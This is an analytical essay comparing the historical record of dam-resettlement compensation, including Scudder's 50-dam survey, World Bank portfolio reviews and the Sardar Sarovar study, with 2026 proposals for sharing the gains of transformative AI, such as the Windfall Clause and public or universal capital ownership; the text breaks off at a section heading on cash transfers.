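# Will people who lose from transformative AI be compensated? What the record of dam resettlement predicts

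## How resettlement promises work, and why they are compared with AI promises

Dam builders and development banks use "resettlement" to mean moving people, or taking their land or livelihood, to make room for a project. The people affected usually have no right to refuse. Governments have resettled people for reservoirs, roads and mines for about seventy years. In China alone, projects displaced at least 40 million people between 1950 and 2000, according to the sociologist Michael Cernea in Cernea and Kanbur's *An Exchange on the Compensation Principle in Resettlement* (2002). Governments and project companies promised compensation nearly everywhere, and many also promised that people would live at least as well afterwards as before. Many of the displaced people still ended up poorer.

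Governments and AI companies are now making a related promise, that people who lose from transformative AI will share in its gains. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly by replacing much human work. Nobody has yet had to keep the AI promise at full scale. Resettlement promises are old enough that researchers have checked whether they were kept, so their record is a natural place to look for a forecast.

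### One household and one dam

In a dam project, the project authority, often a state electricity company, owns the dam. The government gives it the legal power to take land. A lender such as the World Bank supplies part of the money and attaches conditions, including a safeguard policy, a set of rules the borrower must follow to protect people and the environment. The contractor builds the dam and answers to the authority, not to the people in the valley. Displaced people are those who lose home, land or income to the project, whether or not they move. For example, a farmer whose house stands above the waterline but whose fields are flooded counts as displaced. Host communities live where the displaced people arrive, and must share wells, pasture and classrooms with them. The payer is whoever owes the displaced people what they were promised, usually the authority but sometimes the government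 or a private company.

A couple with three children might farm two hectares on the valley floor, holding title to one and working the other by custom, as their parents did. They might also fish in the river and cut firewood in a forest they do not own. The rules the World Bank attaches to its project loans, published with commentary in *Land Acquisition, Restrictions on Land Use and Involuntary Resettlement* (2018), give the order in which things should happen to such a family.

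First, enumerators list everyone who lives in the valley or uses it, make an inventory of houses, fields and trees, and record what each household earns and how. Officials announce a cut-off date, and anyone who moves into the valley after it has no claim. Auditors will later compare the couple's income with the figures recorded then. Projects often run late. If more than about three years pass between the census and the move, the Bank wants a new census, because by then the couple's eldest daughter may have her own household, which the old census does not include.

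The authority uses the survey to draw up a resettlement plan, which sets out who is affected, what they will get, when, and who pays. The plan includes a budget with a reserve for unexpected costs, and a procedure for complaints. The Bank requires the borrower to count the full cost of resettlement as part of the cost of the project. The couple should receive payment for the titled hectare and, if national law recognises the custom, for the other hectare too. A family with no recognisable claim to its land would get the value of its house and crops, and help with resettling instead of payment for the land.

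The authority then takes the land by compulsory purchase, the legal power to buy from an owner who does not want to sell. The couple may negotiate first, and many national laws require the authority to try. The Bank calls the outcome a negotiated settlement and distinguishes it from a voluntary sale, because the couple can negotiate the price but cannot keep the land. Robert Picciotto writes in *Involuntary Resettlement in Infrastructure Projects* that a family that refuses may, in practice, stay until the water rises or a bulldozer arrives.

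Payment should come before the authority takes possession. The World Bank also wants families who live off the land to be able to choose other land instead of cash, unless the borrower can show that no equivalent land is available. Displaced people then move, with transport, an allowance, and a new house or the money for one. The people already living at the new site should have had a say in planning it and keep at least their existing services.

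As long as the couple stay where they are, the authority must settle with them or remove them before it can fill the reservoir. This gives them leverage, meaning something that the losers, or someone acting for them, can withhold from the payer if it does not pay. Once the contractor closes the gates and the lake covers the valley, the couple lose that leverage and cannot go back, while the dam begins to earn money.

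Restoring the couple's income may take longer than building the dam, because fruit trees need several years to bear and the fishing is gone. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, advises in its 2023 *Handbook for Land Acquisition and Involuntary Resettlement* that support for livelihoods often has to continue after construction ends. Where displacement is significant, the World Bank requires the borrower to hire outside professionals for a completion audit, who check whether people live at least as well as before and propose remedies if not. The audit requirement addresses Picciotto's objection that an earlier version of the Bank's policy did not specify when resettlement was over, and that the authorities almost always decided this by themselves.

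### Three promises that sound alike

Suppose the couple's land and house would cost $12,000 to replace, and they earn the equivalent of $2,000 a year, including $700 from the river and the forest. A payer can promise them three different things.

Compensation is payment, in cash or kind, for the assets taken. The usual standard is replacement cost, which is the price of an equivalent asset plus fees, with no deduction for depreciation. For the couple that is $12,000, plus the cost of registering the new title and of moving. Where no market sets a price, the World Bank allows land to be valued by its output, and buildings by the materials and labour needed to replace them, again with no deduction for depreciation. The promise is easy to check because it only requires confirming that the payment arrived, and the payer's duty ends when it does.

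Livelihood restoration means bringing people's income and living standard back to at least the earlier level. In this example, the earlier income is $2,000 a year. The couple could receive all of the $12,000, buy fields on a dry plateau, and earn $1,100 a year. The payer would have kept the promise of compensation, but the family would have lost almost half its income. Cernea, who helped to shape the World Bank's resettlement policy, thinks this outcome results from the method itself. Compensation, he writes, "only returns to the displaced people something that was taken away from them". Often it returns less, because families lose working time while they search for land, and land prices rise when many families with cash look for fields at once. He objects that policies promise to restore or improve livelihoods but rely almost entirely on compensation to do it. He wants additional investment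 in new farms and businesses, funded mainly by giving displaced people a share of the project's benefits.

One of the World Bank's objectives is to assist displaced people "in their efforts to improve, or at least restore" their livelihoods, in real terms. Its auditors must assess whether livelihoods have recovered. Yet for people who lose income, the rules treat the borrower's work as complete once those people have received all the help due to them and an "adequate opportunity" to re-establish themselves. A promise of an opportunity is weaker than a promise of an income, because a payer can keep it while the couple still earn $1,100. Even the weaker promise is hard to keep. The Bank Information Center's *Reforming IFC Performance Standard 5 on Land Acquisition and Involuntary Resettlement* (2026), a paper by civil society groups, calls livelihood restoration "extraordinarily difficult"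 to carry out properly.

Benefit-sharing gives people who lose from a project a continuing part of its gains, beyond payment for their losses. In hydropower it can be a share of revenue or of the company's equity, a community development fund, or cheaper electricity, according to IFC's *Benefit Sharing Resource Page* (2018). For the couple it might mean $150 a year for as long as the turbines run. Somebody would then have to keep accounts and make payments for decades. The World Bank asks that displaced people benefit directly from the project, such as through preferential access to jobs, but only as the project's nature "may warrant".

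In practice the three overlap. IFC's *Capturing Hydropower's Promise*, which draws on two years of research at hydropower sites, defines benefit-sharing as going beyond compensation but acknowledges that the "lines blur". If the lake floods a school, the new one at the resettlement site replaces a lost asset, but the developer may well list it as a benefit. A promise that "affected families will benefit" is similarly ambiguous. The couple may take it to mean a secure income or a share of the revenue, while the payer means a single payment of $12,000.

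### The test that asks whether the winners could pay

Dams that leave some people worse off still get approved, partly because of how economists judge projects. Their strictest standard is the Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Hardly any large project meets it. In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins objected to the apparent alternative, adding up gains and losses, arguing that there was no scientific way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

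Nicholas Kaldor proposed a way round this in 1939. His example was the repeal of the Corn Laws, the British tariffs on grain, which made bread cheaper and cost landlords part of their income. The government could always have taxed those who gained and made the landlords whole, Kaldor argued, so an economist could call repeal an improvement without comparing anybody's happiness. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, built the same idea into a general theory a few months later. By the Kaldor–Hicks test, a project passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. They do not have to do it. In numbers:

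- A dam is worth $100 million to electricity users and irrigating farmers, after the cost of building it, and costs the people of the valley $30 million.
- The winners could pay the $30 million and keep $70 million, so the dam passes, whether they then pay $30 million, $3 million or nothing.

Kaldor and Hicks both recognised that their test did not require anyone to be paid. In a passage quoted in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Kaldor wrote that whether the landlords should actually get the money was a political question on which an economist, as an economist, could hardly pronounce. Hicks admitted that past reformers had usually not paid, and that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims" long enough to give sound policy a bad name. He wanted economists to consider every reform together with some measure of compensation, and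 to count any production lost because of the compensation itself, but he did not conclude that governments should always compensate. The economist Ravi Kanbur, in his half of the exchange with Cernea, remarks that "compensation in principle" would be a better name than "compensation principle", because the usual name sounds as if somebody had to pay.

There are two serious arguments for the test. First, if every project had to leave nobody worse off, very few would go ahead, and many that help the poor would be blocked. Second, if a government approves many projects, each with positive net gains, a person who loses from one may gain from the next, so that over time nearly everyone comes out ahead. Kanbur accepts the first argument but shows that the second holds only if each project is small and the losses fall at random. Large dams meet neither condition, and a family that has lost its farm,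 its fishing and its neighbours in one year cannot easily wait for the next project. Economists' preferred remedy is to give extra weight to poor people's gains and losses before adding them up. The World Bank wrote such weights into its operational manual in 1980, but two of the method's inventors, Ian Little and James Mirrlees, later reported that its staff had hardly ever used them.

The test is also logically flawed. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that when a change produces more of one good and less of another, the test can approve the change and then approve reversing it, as The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law explains. The bigger problem for the couple in the valley is that the test doesn't require anyone to pay them. The economist David Pearce notes in Cernea's *The Economics of Involuntary Resettlement* (1999) that cost-benefit analysis needs only the possibility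 of compensation, while the World Bank's resettlement policy requires the payment itself. In the same volume, Cernea argues that payment is morally necessary because gains to other families do not cancel the harm to a displaced family.

A dam can be justified on the grounds that its gains are large enough to compensate the people it displaces, whether or not they are ever compensated. The calculation therefore gives the payer no reason to pay. That reason has to come from a law, a lender's condition, money set aside before the valley floods, or someone with the power to stop the work. A promise to compensate the losers is about as reliable as the arrangement that backs it.

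### The parallel with AI

Most people who expect transformative AI also expect very large total gains. The losses would be more concentrated, falling first on people whose wages depend on work that AI comes to do. Compensation would come later, from profits or tax revenue that do not yet exist, under proposals that vary widely in how binding they are. On these assumptions, transformative AI would easily pass the Kaldor–Hicks test, as a good dam does, but the test does not require that losers actually be paid. The comparison predates the current debate. Kanbur's paper opens with workers displaced by new technology and families displaced by dams as examples of people who lose from development.

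The comparison still has to be tested. Governments don't take translators' jobs by compulsory purchase, and surveyors can't map the people AI will affect as they can map those a reservoir will flood. The founders of the theory also disagreed about whether losers from technology have the same claim. Hicks accepted the view that people should have allowed for such risks, and thought it "probably a decisive consideration" against compensating for ordinary changes such as inventions. But he meant ordinary changes, and hardly anyone choosing a trade could have allowed for a second industrial revolution. Earlier, in 1938, Harold Hotelling, whom Kanbur quotes, had no sympathy with the handweavers who tried to wreck the power looms, but he held that where losses bring serious hardship "there must be compensation, or at least relief to cover subsistence".

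## How often resettlement promises were kept

The best-known record of what happens to people displaced by large dams comes from the anthropologist Thayer Scudder, who had studied displaced communities since the 1950s. His *A Comparative Survey of Dam-induced Resettlement in 50 Cases* (2005) found that most of the people displaced usually ended up poorer. The World Bank's reviews of its own projects look much better at first, and a survey in western India found resettled families who had gained. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers counted different kinds of project, defined success differently, and had to decide how to treat cases with no recorded outcome.

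### Scudder's 50 dams

Nobody keeps a register of every dam that displaced people and what happened to those people, so Scudder could not draw a random sample. He could include a dam only if others had written enough about its resettlement. *The Impacts on Livelihoods and Social Capital from Dam-Induced Resettlement* (Minardi 2019), a thesis that builds on his survey, lists his sources as journal articles, doctoral dissertations, reports by historians and environmentalists, World Bank evaluations, and case studies by the World Commission on Dams, an independent body that reviewed the record of large dams in the late 1990s. Eight of the 50 dams in his survey were in the United States, Canada or Norway.

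Scudder then coded each case, sorting the written accounts into fixed categories he could count. The most important measure was whether the living standard of the majority of displaced people rose, returned to its old level or fell after the move. He did all the coding himself, which kept it consistent, but nobody knows how far a second reader would have agreed with him. He also already had a theory that successful resettlement passes through four stages: planning, an initial drop in living standards, economic development and a handover to the next generation. He thought displaced people rarely get past the second stage.

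For six dams he could not judge the outcome. The other 44 came out like this:

| What happened to most displaced people | Dams | Share of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Living standards improved | 3 | 7% |
| Living standards returned to the earlier level | 5 | 11% |
| The project left them worse off | 36 | 82% |

In 8 of 44 cases (18%), people got at least what a promise to restore their livelihoods would have given them. Scudder rated outcomes whether or not anyone had made such a promise, so this is strictly a recovery rate, not a rate of kept promises. It also doesn't show differences within each valley, since a single rating covers thousands of families.

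Some of Scudder's tables list 10 positive cases instead of 8. In the extra two, the project made most people poorer, but they later recovered by other means, such as jobs unrelated to the dam. A family mostly cares whether it recovered, so the relevant figure for families is 10 of 44, or 23%. For judging how far to trust a payer, 8 is the better count, because the payer did not bring about the recovery in the other two cases.

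Researchers are probably more likely to write about a resettlement that went badly, so successful ones may be missing from Scudder's sample. If successes were half as likely as failures to be written about, the 8 recorded successes would represent 16, and the true success rate would be 16 out of 52, or 31%. For the true rate to be one half, successes would have to be four and a half times less likely to be written about. Selection that strong is possible, but selection alone doesn't seem to explain Scudder's result. The six dams he could not judge matter less. If all of them had succeeded, the rate would be 14 out of 50, or 28%, and if all had failed, it would be 16%.

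Scudder also found no significant improvement over time, although lenders and governments had adopted better policies on paper. This finding is weaker than the overall count, because with only eight successes over several decades, a statistical test could easily miss a modest improvement. But Skinner's (2019) review of the journal literature since the early 1970s, *Resettlement from large dams*, similarly noted that lenders had kept revising their safeguard policies without any published confirmation that displaced people did better as a result.

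### The World Bank's count, and the cases nobody could rate

The World Bank has information on its projects that Scudder did not, including ordinary projects that anthropologists don't study. The Bank's *Resettlement and development* (1994) reports the results of a staff review, begun in 1992, of every project in its portfolio that had involved resettlement between 1986 and 1993. The review examined whether operations followed policy. Maninder Gill, the Bank official responsible for resettlement policy, later recalled at a public discussion that fewer than half of the projects reviewed had resettlement plans (International Consortium of Investigative Journalists [ICIJ], 2016). Without a plan, a displaced family may have no record with which to show that the authority fell short.

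Gill contrasted this with the present: "Now, at least, all projects have plans." Cernea sharply disputed his account of progress. A Bank study published two years earlier had also found many projects with no plan on record. The Bank accepts a framework, which sets rules for later plans, when a project's sites are not yet fixed. Of 172 projects with a framework, only 31 had a plan in the Bank's electronic records. Some of the others may have displaced nobody, because staff often asked for a framework as a precaution.

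That study, the World Bank's *Involuntary Resettlement Portfolio Review* (2014), is the Bank's most systematic attempt to rate outcomes. A team of resettlement specialists reviewed 59 projects that the Bank had approved in its financial years 2005 to 2009 and that had been under way for at least three years. They drew 42 at random from 126 projects that had a plan when approved, and 17 from 31 projects that had started with a framework and produced a plan later. Random selection removes Scudder's problem of relying on whichever cases people chose to write about, though the sample excludes projects with no plan at all. The reviewers read the files, sometimes asked project staff for more information, and graded each outcome on a four-step scale from satisfactory to unsatisfactory, or marked it "don't know" or "not applicable".

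In the table below, "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory" each include the moderate grade. The last two columns are calculated from the reviewers' counts.

| Outcome | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Don't know | Not applicable | Satisfactory share of rated projects | Possible share of all applicable projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for land and other assets | 41 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 82% | 72–84% |
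| Relocation | 15 | 2 | 27 | 15 | 88% | 34–95% |
| Restoration of income or livelihoods | 17 | 2 | 24 | 16 | 89% | 40–95% |
| Overall resettlement outcome | 34 | 7 | 15 | 3 | 83% | 61–88% |

The reviewers called the results "overwhelmingly" satisfactory for projects with enough information to rate. For income restoration, that description rests on 19 projects. Income restoration was relevant in 43, and in 24 of those, more than half, the reviewers could not tell what had happened. If all 24 failed, the success rate is 17 out of 43, or 40%. If all succeeded, it is 41 out of 43, or 95%. In general, if *q* is the share of the unrated projects that restored people's incomes, then

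success rate = (17 + 24*q*) / 43.

The success rate is 89% if the unrated projects are left out, which assumes they did as well as the rated ones. It falls to 67% if half of the unrated projects succeeded, and to 50% if they did only as well as Scudder's dams. The gap between the rate if every unrated project succeeded and the rate if every one failed equals the share of projects that were unrated, here 56 percentage points. For compensation the gap is only 12 points, because the files nearly always contained something about payments. Before accepting any reported success rate, a reader needs to know how many cases could not be assessed.

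The evidence on which end of the range is more likely is mixed. The reviewers found that the borrower's capacity to manage resettlement was the best predictor of good ratings, and an agency that cannot manage resettlement probably cannot report on it either. The fate of relocated people was unknown in 63% of the projects that moved 200 people or more, against 29% of the smaller ones. In several projects, the Bank rated resettlement satisfactory in its own progress reports until serious trouble became public. But some relocations had not finished, and the reviewers noted that staff tended to document a borrower's capacity only when something went wrong, so a thin file may sometimes mean that things went well. After project staff responded to the draft ratings, the reviewers changed 31 of them, including 21 that had been "don't know", which shows that some of the missing information existed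 but had never reached the files.

The lower bound of 40% is also uncertain because it takes the 17 satisfactory ratings at face value. The reviewers based them on whether the borrower had delivered training, jobs or extra payments, and acknowledged that they had "no direct evidence" that incomes had recovered. In one project the authority moved market vendors about 100 feet to a better market, and the reviewers reasonably assumed that the vendors' livelihoods had survived. In other projects they had less basis for that inference. Only two of the 59 projects reported any data on outcomes such as changes in income or housing, so the Bank could document restored incomes in at most two. In one of these, in China, income per head rose from just over 3,000 yuan to over 5,000 by 2010, and 77.5% of the households interviewed said their life was better than before.

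The 16 "not applicable" ratings are not completely reliable either. The reviewers found that planners usually treated people who lost part of their land as if their income were unaffected, and rarely planned economic help for people who lost more than a tenth of their productive assets. Some of these projects may therefore have cost people income that nobody measured. This could easily have happened to the farming couple in the valley if they kept their house and one field.

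The Bank's 40% is more than twice Scudder's 18%, even with every unknown project counted as a failure. Much of the difference probably comes from the size of the impacts. The Bank's sample included road widening, power lines and urban works, and the reviewers called an impact significant once it reached about 200 people. They could confirm a loss of income on that scale in only nine projects. A family that loses a strip of its field to a road can usually carry on farming, but a whole community loses its fields, forest and river together when a reservoir fills. The measures also differed, since Scudder asked whether most people's living standards had recovered, while the Bank's reviewers mostly had to ask whether the borrower had carried out the plan.

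In announcing an action plan, the World Bank (2015) admitted that it had not supervised resettlement or carried out its plans well enough, and that it had no strong system for tracking whether projects followed its policies. A year later the Inspection Panel, which investigates complaints from people affected by Bank projects, added that many of the cases it had investigated had not achieved the ultimate goal of the Bank's resettlement policy, which is resettlement that works as a development programme in its own right (World Bank, 2016). These cases confirm that the failures went beyond poor record-keeping, but they are weak evidence of how common failure is because they came from complaints.

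### Eight dams in six countries

*Involuntary Resettlement* (2000), a study by the World Bank's evaluation department, examines fewer cases in more depth. It covers eight dam projects in Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Thailand and Togo, which together displaced nearly 500,000 people. Resettlement problems were more common among these projects than across the Bank's whole portfolio, largely because more recently approved projects had generally had fewer problems. Three of the eight were also among the most controversial the Bank had financed. The sample therefore can't be used to estimate a general success rate, and is more useful for seeing how incomes recovered or failed to recover.

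The two Chinese dams did best. At Shuikou, which displaced about 84,000 people, incomes returned to their earlier level by 1994, two years after the last families moved, and were 44% higher by 1996. Planners had expected traditional farming to support 74% of the displaced people. When that proved unrealistic, local officials developed fisheries, oyster beds, orchards and small factories, so three quarters found other work. Incomes rose more slowly at Yantan, which was more remote and had no booming coastal economy to draw on. The government supplied grain until households reached the target income, and moved several thousand of them to sugar estates and a state farm elsewhere in the province.

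The evaluators found that resettlement failed in Brazil and Togo, for nearly opposite reasons. At Itaparica in Brazil, displaced people had organised and won irrigated plots near the reservoir, but the soil was sandy and irrigation was very expensive. The cost was on course to reach almost $200,000 per household, and the families still depended on free water and maintenance payments. At Nangbeto in Togo, resettlement looked successful at first. The new land was thinly populated, so families could go on rotating their fields. Then other people moved in and the population grew. Farmers had to crop the same land every year without money for fertiliser, and yields fell. Incomes declined for years without the responsible agency noticing.

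The results in Indonesia, India and Thailand fall in between. At Kedung Ombo, on Java, planners expected 90% of the displaced people to join a government programme that moved families to other islands. Only a quarter did, and about 60% resettled themselves around the reservoir, where many took jobs in nearby towns. Their incomes rose quickly because central Java's economy was growing. This is a good example of the recoveries Scudder kept separate, since the project authority had planned something else. Some who joined the programme were still waiting for their oil palms 12 years later. At Upper Krishna in India, which displaced some 240,000 people, incomes had begun to rise after a long decline. On two smaller dams in Maharashtra, some families prospered on irrigated land while many got little or no water. At Pak Mun in Thailand, the authority raised its price for land fivefold, and people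 used the money to change occupation and acquire assets, but a dispute over the river's fish remained unresolved.

Events did not follow the plan in any of the six countries. The better cases were those where officials monitored incomes and changed course when the plan failed. Results also depend on when they are measured. Evaluators would have recorded a success at Nangbeto soon after the move and a failure at Upper Krishna during the decline. Skinner found that some measures of wellbeing shift over 10 to 20 years, and suggested that some families may benefit fully only in the second generation. He says the usual resettlement programme lasts three to five years.

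### Comparisons across the research literature

To update Scudder's survey, Minardi and three other students coded peer-reviewed articles published from 1980 to 2019 on hydroelectric dams in the Global South. This gave 101 cases from 50 dams in 21 countries. Unlike Scudder, Minardi left out dams in rich countries. She covered only people who moved under an official programme. She divided livelihoods into five kinds of resource, or "capital": natural (land, water, forest), physical (houses, tools, roads), human (health, education), financial (income, savings) and social (relatives, neighbours and associations people can turn to). At least one of the five had changed in 90 of the 101 cases. The most common forms of decline were loss of land, poorer soil, changes in access to food, lower income and the abandonment of fishing and farming.

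The figure of 90 out of 101 is not a failure rate of 89%, because a change in one category can be an improvement, and a family can lose its fishing and still be richer. The 101 cases are also not independent, since they come from only 50 dams. The thesis mostly adds detail to Scudder about what people lose, particularly relationships. Social capital fell in 23 cases, often leading to lower income, ethnic tension and worse mental health. Scudder had left this loss out of his analysis but mentioned in a note that at 15 of his dams the authorities could not or would not resettle people in the communities they preferred.

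*Impacts of hydropower development on locals' livelihoods in the Global South* (Castro-Diaz, García and colleagues, 2023) uses the same five categories to compare communities living near the construction sites of 33 large dams. Natural, social, human and financial capital mostly fell, while physical capital often rose because people got better houses and infrastructure. This is the one systematic gain in the recent comparative literature, and it helps explain how an official can point to a row of new brick houses in a village that an anthropologist describes as impoverished. A contractor can deliver a house on schedule, but not an income from a river and a forest, or a network of neighbours who lend money and share labour.

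The study also looked for combinations of conditions that went with each result, scoring how strongly each condition held in each case. Where local communities had no part in decisions, every kind of capital except physical tended to decline. Because this pattern comes from published accounts, it cannot show that participation would have prevented the losses. Governments that listen to villagers may also differ in many other ways.

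These two comparisons should not count as independent confirmations. Laura Castro-Diaz was among the students who coded articles with Minardi, and both studies rely on peer-reviewed case studies of hydropower dams in the same parts of the world, so any bias in what journals publish would affect both. Skinner found that the overwhelming majority of publications described bad or inadequate outcomes, and urged researchers to seek out the parts of resettlement that worked, "rather than further describing what went wrong". If researchers have neglected the successes, nobody yet knows how many there are.

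### Sardar Sarovar after thirty years

The strongest contrary evidence comes from the Sardar Sarovar dam in the Indian state of Gujarat, one of the most disputed dams in the world, which displaced more than 100,000 people. In 1992 an independent commission set up by the World Bank warned that the displaced tribal families might fall into debt and lose their new land to moneylenders. Aiyar and Kaushal (2018) tested such predictions in *Are Resettled Oustees from the Sardar Sarovar Dam Project Better off Today*, using a 2017 household survey conducted about three decades after most of the families had moved.

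The survey had no data on the families' lives before the move, so it used families who had stayed nearby to show what staying would have been like. In some villages the reservoir flooded only the low ground, and families on higher ground were allowed to stay. The survey compared 401 randomly chosen resettled households in 25 villages with 401 households in four of these partly flooded villages. Some of the results appear below, first for all respondents and then for literate respondents only.

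| Percentage of households with | Resettled, all | Stayed, all | Resettled, literate | Stayed, literate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle or other two-wheeler | 61 | 31 | 64 | 69 |
| Mobile phone | 88 | 59 | 92 | 80 |
| Refrigerator | 16 | 14 | 19 | 40 |
| Electricity | 95 | 71 | 96 | 90 |
| Running water | 46 | 37 | 42 | 60 |
| Own land that they farm themselves | 83 | 65 | 83 | 57 |

The resettled families were clearly better off on most measures. They were also much less likely to depend on work as farm labourers or on marginal plots (4% against 23%), so the commission's fear that they would lose their land proved wrong for this group. Illiterate households gained most, although people who feared for the most vulnerable had expected the opposite.

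Among literate families, those who had stayed were more likely than those who had been resettled to own a refrigerator or have running water, and about as likely to own a motorcycle. Since 59% of resettled respondents could read, compared with 31% of those who stayed, part of the overall gap between the groups reflects their difference in literacy. Aiyar and Kaushal adjusted for age and literacy and got similar results for the groups as a whole. They also pointed out that resettlement may have caused some of the difference in literacy, because it brought schools within reach. If so, comparing only people with the same education would understate the benefit of resettlement.

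The comparison has other limits. Families on the high ground had also lived beside a rising reservoir and lost neighbours, and perhaps access to land, so they show what it was like to stay next to the dam rather than what life would have been like without it. People on the valley floor may also have been better or worse off than people on the slopes before the dam. The survey counted possessions and services but relied on a general question for income, and 48% agreed that their income and job opportunities had improved substantially, while 27% disagreed. It covered only Gujarat, which Aiyar and Kaushal chose partly because it had the best reputation. The study left out about 38,000 displaced families in Madhya Pradesh and 4,000 in Maharashtra, most of whom resettled in their own states. Aiyar and Kaushal describe other states' performance as "sometimes" terrible.

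Of the resettled respondents, 54% said they would trade what they had now for their old amount of land in the old village. Aiyar and Kaushal attribute this mainly to nostalgia, since people in the forest were materially worse off. But the resettled families had also lost grazing, firewood and fodder, which were not in the list of assets, and some mentioned this in interviews. Their preference is at least a reason to doubt that consumer goods measure everything a promise to restore livelihoods should cover. Of the families who had stayed, 31% said they would take the government's package and 53% said they would not.

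The gains are evidence that resettlement can leave people materially better off, but Gujarat achieved them by going far beyond compensation. The state promised every man over 18 in a displaced family five acres of land, whatever the family had farmed before, and it found farmers in the irrigated area who were willing to sell. Much of the families' earlier land had been forest plots that officials regarded as illegal encroachment, so paying replacement cost for legally owned land would have given many of them very little. The men who felt most cheated had been under 18 at the cut-off date and got no land.

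### Paid, paid enough, restored

Promises to pay something for lost assets have the best record. The Bank's 2014 review included 57 projects where people lost assets. The files usually recorded payments, and the reviewers rated compensation at least moderately satisfactory in 41 of these projects. Late payment was still common. The reviewers noted delays in nine projects, mostly because governments had run short of money, and a few authorities paid interest to make up for the delay. One African project paid nothing for kiosks it removed and trees it felled along a road.

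The evidence that people were paid enough is weaker. Of the 57 projects, 32 (56%) were rated fully satisfactory, which meant that the files pointed to payment at replacement cost. Most of the projects with the moderate grade had paid late, and three had paid less than their own plan specified. If all seven projects rated unknown had paid in full, the share would reach 68%. Both figures may be too high, since the reviewers complained that the files seldom discussed whether the amounts were adequate. In one African project that they rated unsatisfactory, most of the people interviewed said they had received far less than replacement cost.

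The promise to restore people's livelihoods has the worst record and is the most poorly documented. For a large dam that displaces whole communities, the best starting estimate is about a one-in-five chance that livelihoods are restored, or perhaps one in three if researchers have overlooked many successes. The rate may be much higher for smaller projects under a lender's supervision, but the Bank's files are consistent with anything from 40% to 95%, and even the lower figure depends on ratings that few projects backed with income data. Payers who restored livelihoods, as at Shuikou and in Gujarat, supplied new land or new work well beyond payment for what people had lost. The Bank's reviewers did not rate benefit-sharing, so there is no range to report for it.

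## What the AI compensation proposals of 2026 commit anyone to

Nobody has written the equivalent of a resettlement plan for transformative AI. During 2026 two leading AI companies, a US senator and the US president all argued that the public should share in AI's gains, and their proposals run from monthly cash to half the shares of every large AI company. Most of them leave open at least one point that such a plan has to settle, such as who pays or how much. They also differ in what happens if the money never comes, which depends on the state a proposal has reached:

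- An idea in a paper is a recommendation. If nobody acts on it, nobody has broken a promise.
- In a voluntary pledge, a payer announces what it will do. Critics can embarrass a payer that backs out, but they usually can't make it pay.
- A bill is a draft law, and it binds nobody until the legislature passes it.
- A binding obligation rests on a law in force or a signed contract, so a court can order the payer to perform.

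### Ordering the proposals by control

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare the main proposals for a world with artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI and robots that could do most people's jobs. Most income in that world might come from capital, such as companies, machines and data centres. The two researchers, who work at the research group Epoch AI, therefore order the proposals by how much control over capital each would give to ordinary people, from least to most:

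1. Philanthropic giving: the owners give some of their income away because they choose to.
2. Universal basic income: the government pays everyone cash. People influence the companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them.
3. A sovereign wealth fund, or public wealth fund: the state owns shares and distributes the returns. It can vote as a shareholder, and it keeps its dividends if a company moves abroad.
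4. Universal basic capital: each person owns shares or other assets, perhaps with limits on selling them, and gets the dividends and votes directly.
5. Universal basic capital with kill switches: each person also gets a device that can shut down some of the actual equipment.

Trammell and Ho admit that the kill switch may sound cartoonish, but they include it because of a worry about basic income. Workers can strike, which has given governments and employers a reason to share. If robots did all the work, people would depend on the state to keep supporting them when they had no labor left to withhold. Someone with a kill switch could stop a machine much as strikers stop a factory. A family facing resettlement has the same kind of leverage while it still lives on land the reservoir will flood.

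They also think the worry may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support disabled and elderly people whose labour employers don't value highly. That is fair evidence that the countries taxing the AI companies would support their own citizens. It is weaker evidence that they would support people elsewhere, such as call-centre workers in Manila, who don't have the political influence that pensioners get from voting in those countries.

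The ordering leaves out how the state would raise the money, a question Trammell and Ho deliberately set aside. Control is also separate from legal force. A signed contract to give money away would bind a company more firmly than a plan for universal share ownership that exists only in a paper.

### Gifts

The oldest of these proposals, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), suggests that AI companies promise by contract, before they are very rich, to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. The amount depends on a company's annual profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy.

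| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Part of that slice the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The slices work like income tax bands. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output might be $268 trillion. It would give nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion, and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion, for a total of $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06% of world output that year, so it would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20% band.

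Payment under the clause depends on a single company's profit, regardless of what anyone has lost. If ten AI companies each earned 0.9% of world output, together they would give away 0.08% of world output. A single company earning the same combined 9% would give away 1.6%, twenty times as much, though just as many people might be out of work. If competition drove down the price of AI, customers would get most of the gains and the clause might never apply.

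The money would go to a "distributor", the organisation on the other side of the contract, which could take several forms. O'Keefe and colleagues want it to help people in any country who lose work through no fault of their own, and point out that taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. They offer the bands only as an illustration, and no AI company is publicly known to have signed such a clause. Signing one would create an obligation, though how well courts could enforce it is a separate question.

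One large gift has taken legal form. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and reorganised in 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still technically controls the company, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). At the reorganisation, OpenAI announced that the Foundation would hold a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion. Later share sales may have reduced that percentage. The Foundation owns its shares outright, so this part of the gains has left private hands. But the Foundation decides which causes to support, and a translator who loses her clients has no claim on its money.

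### Cash

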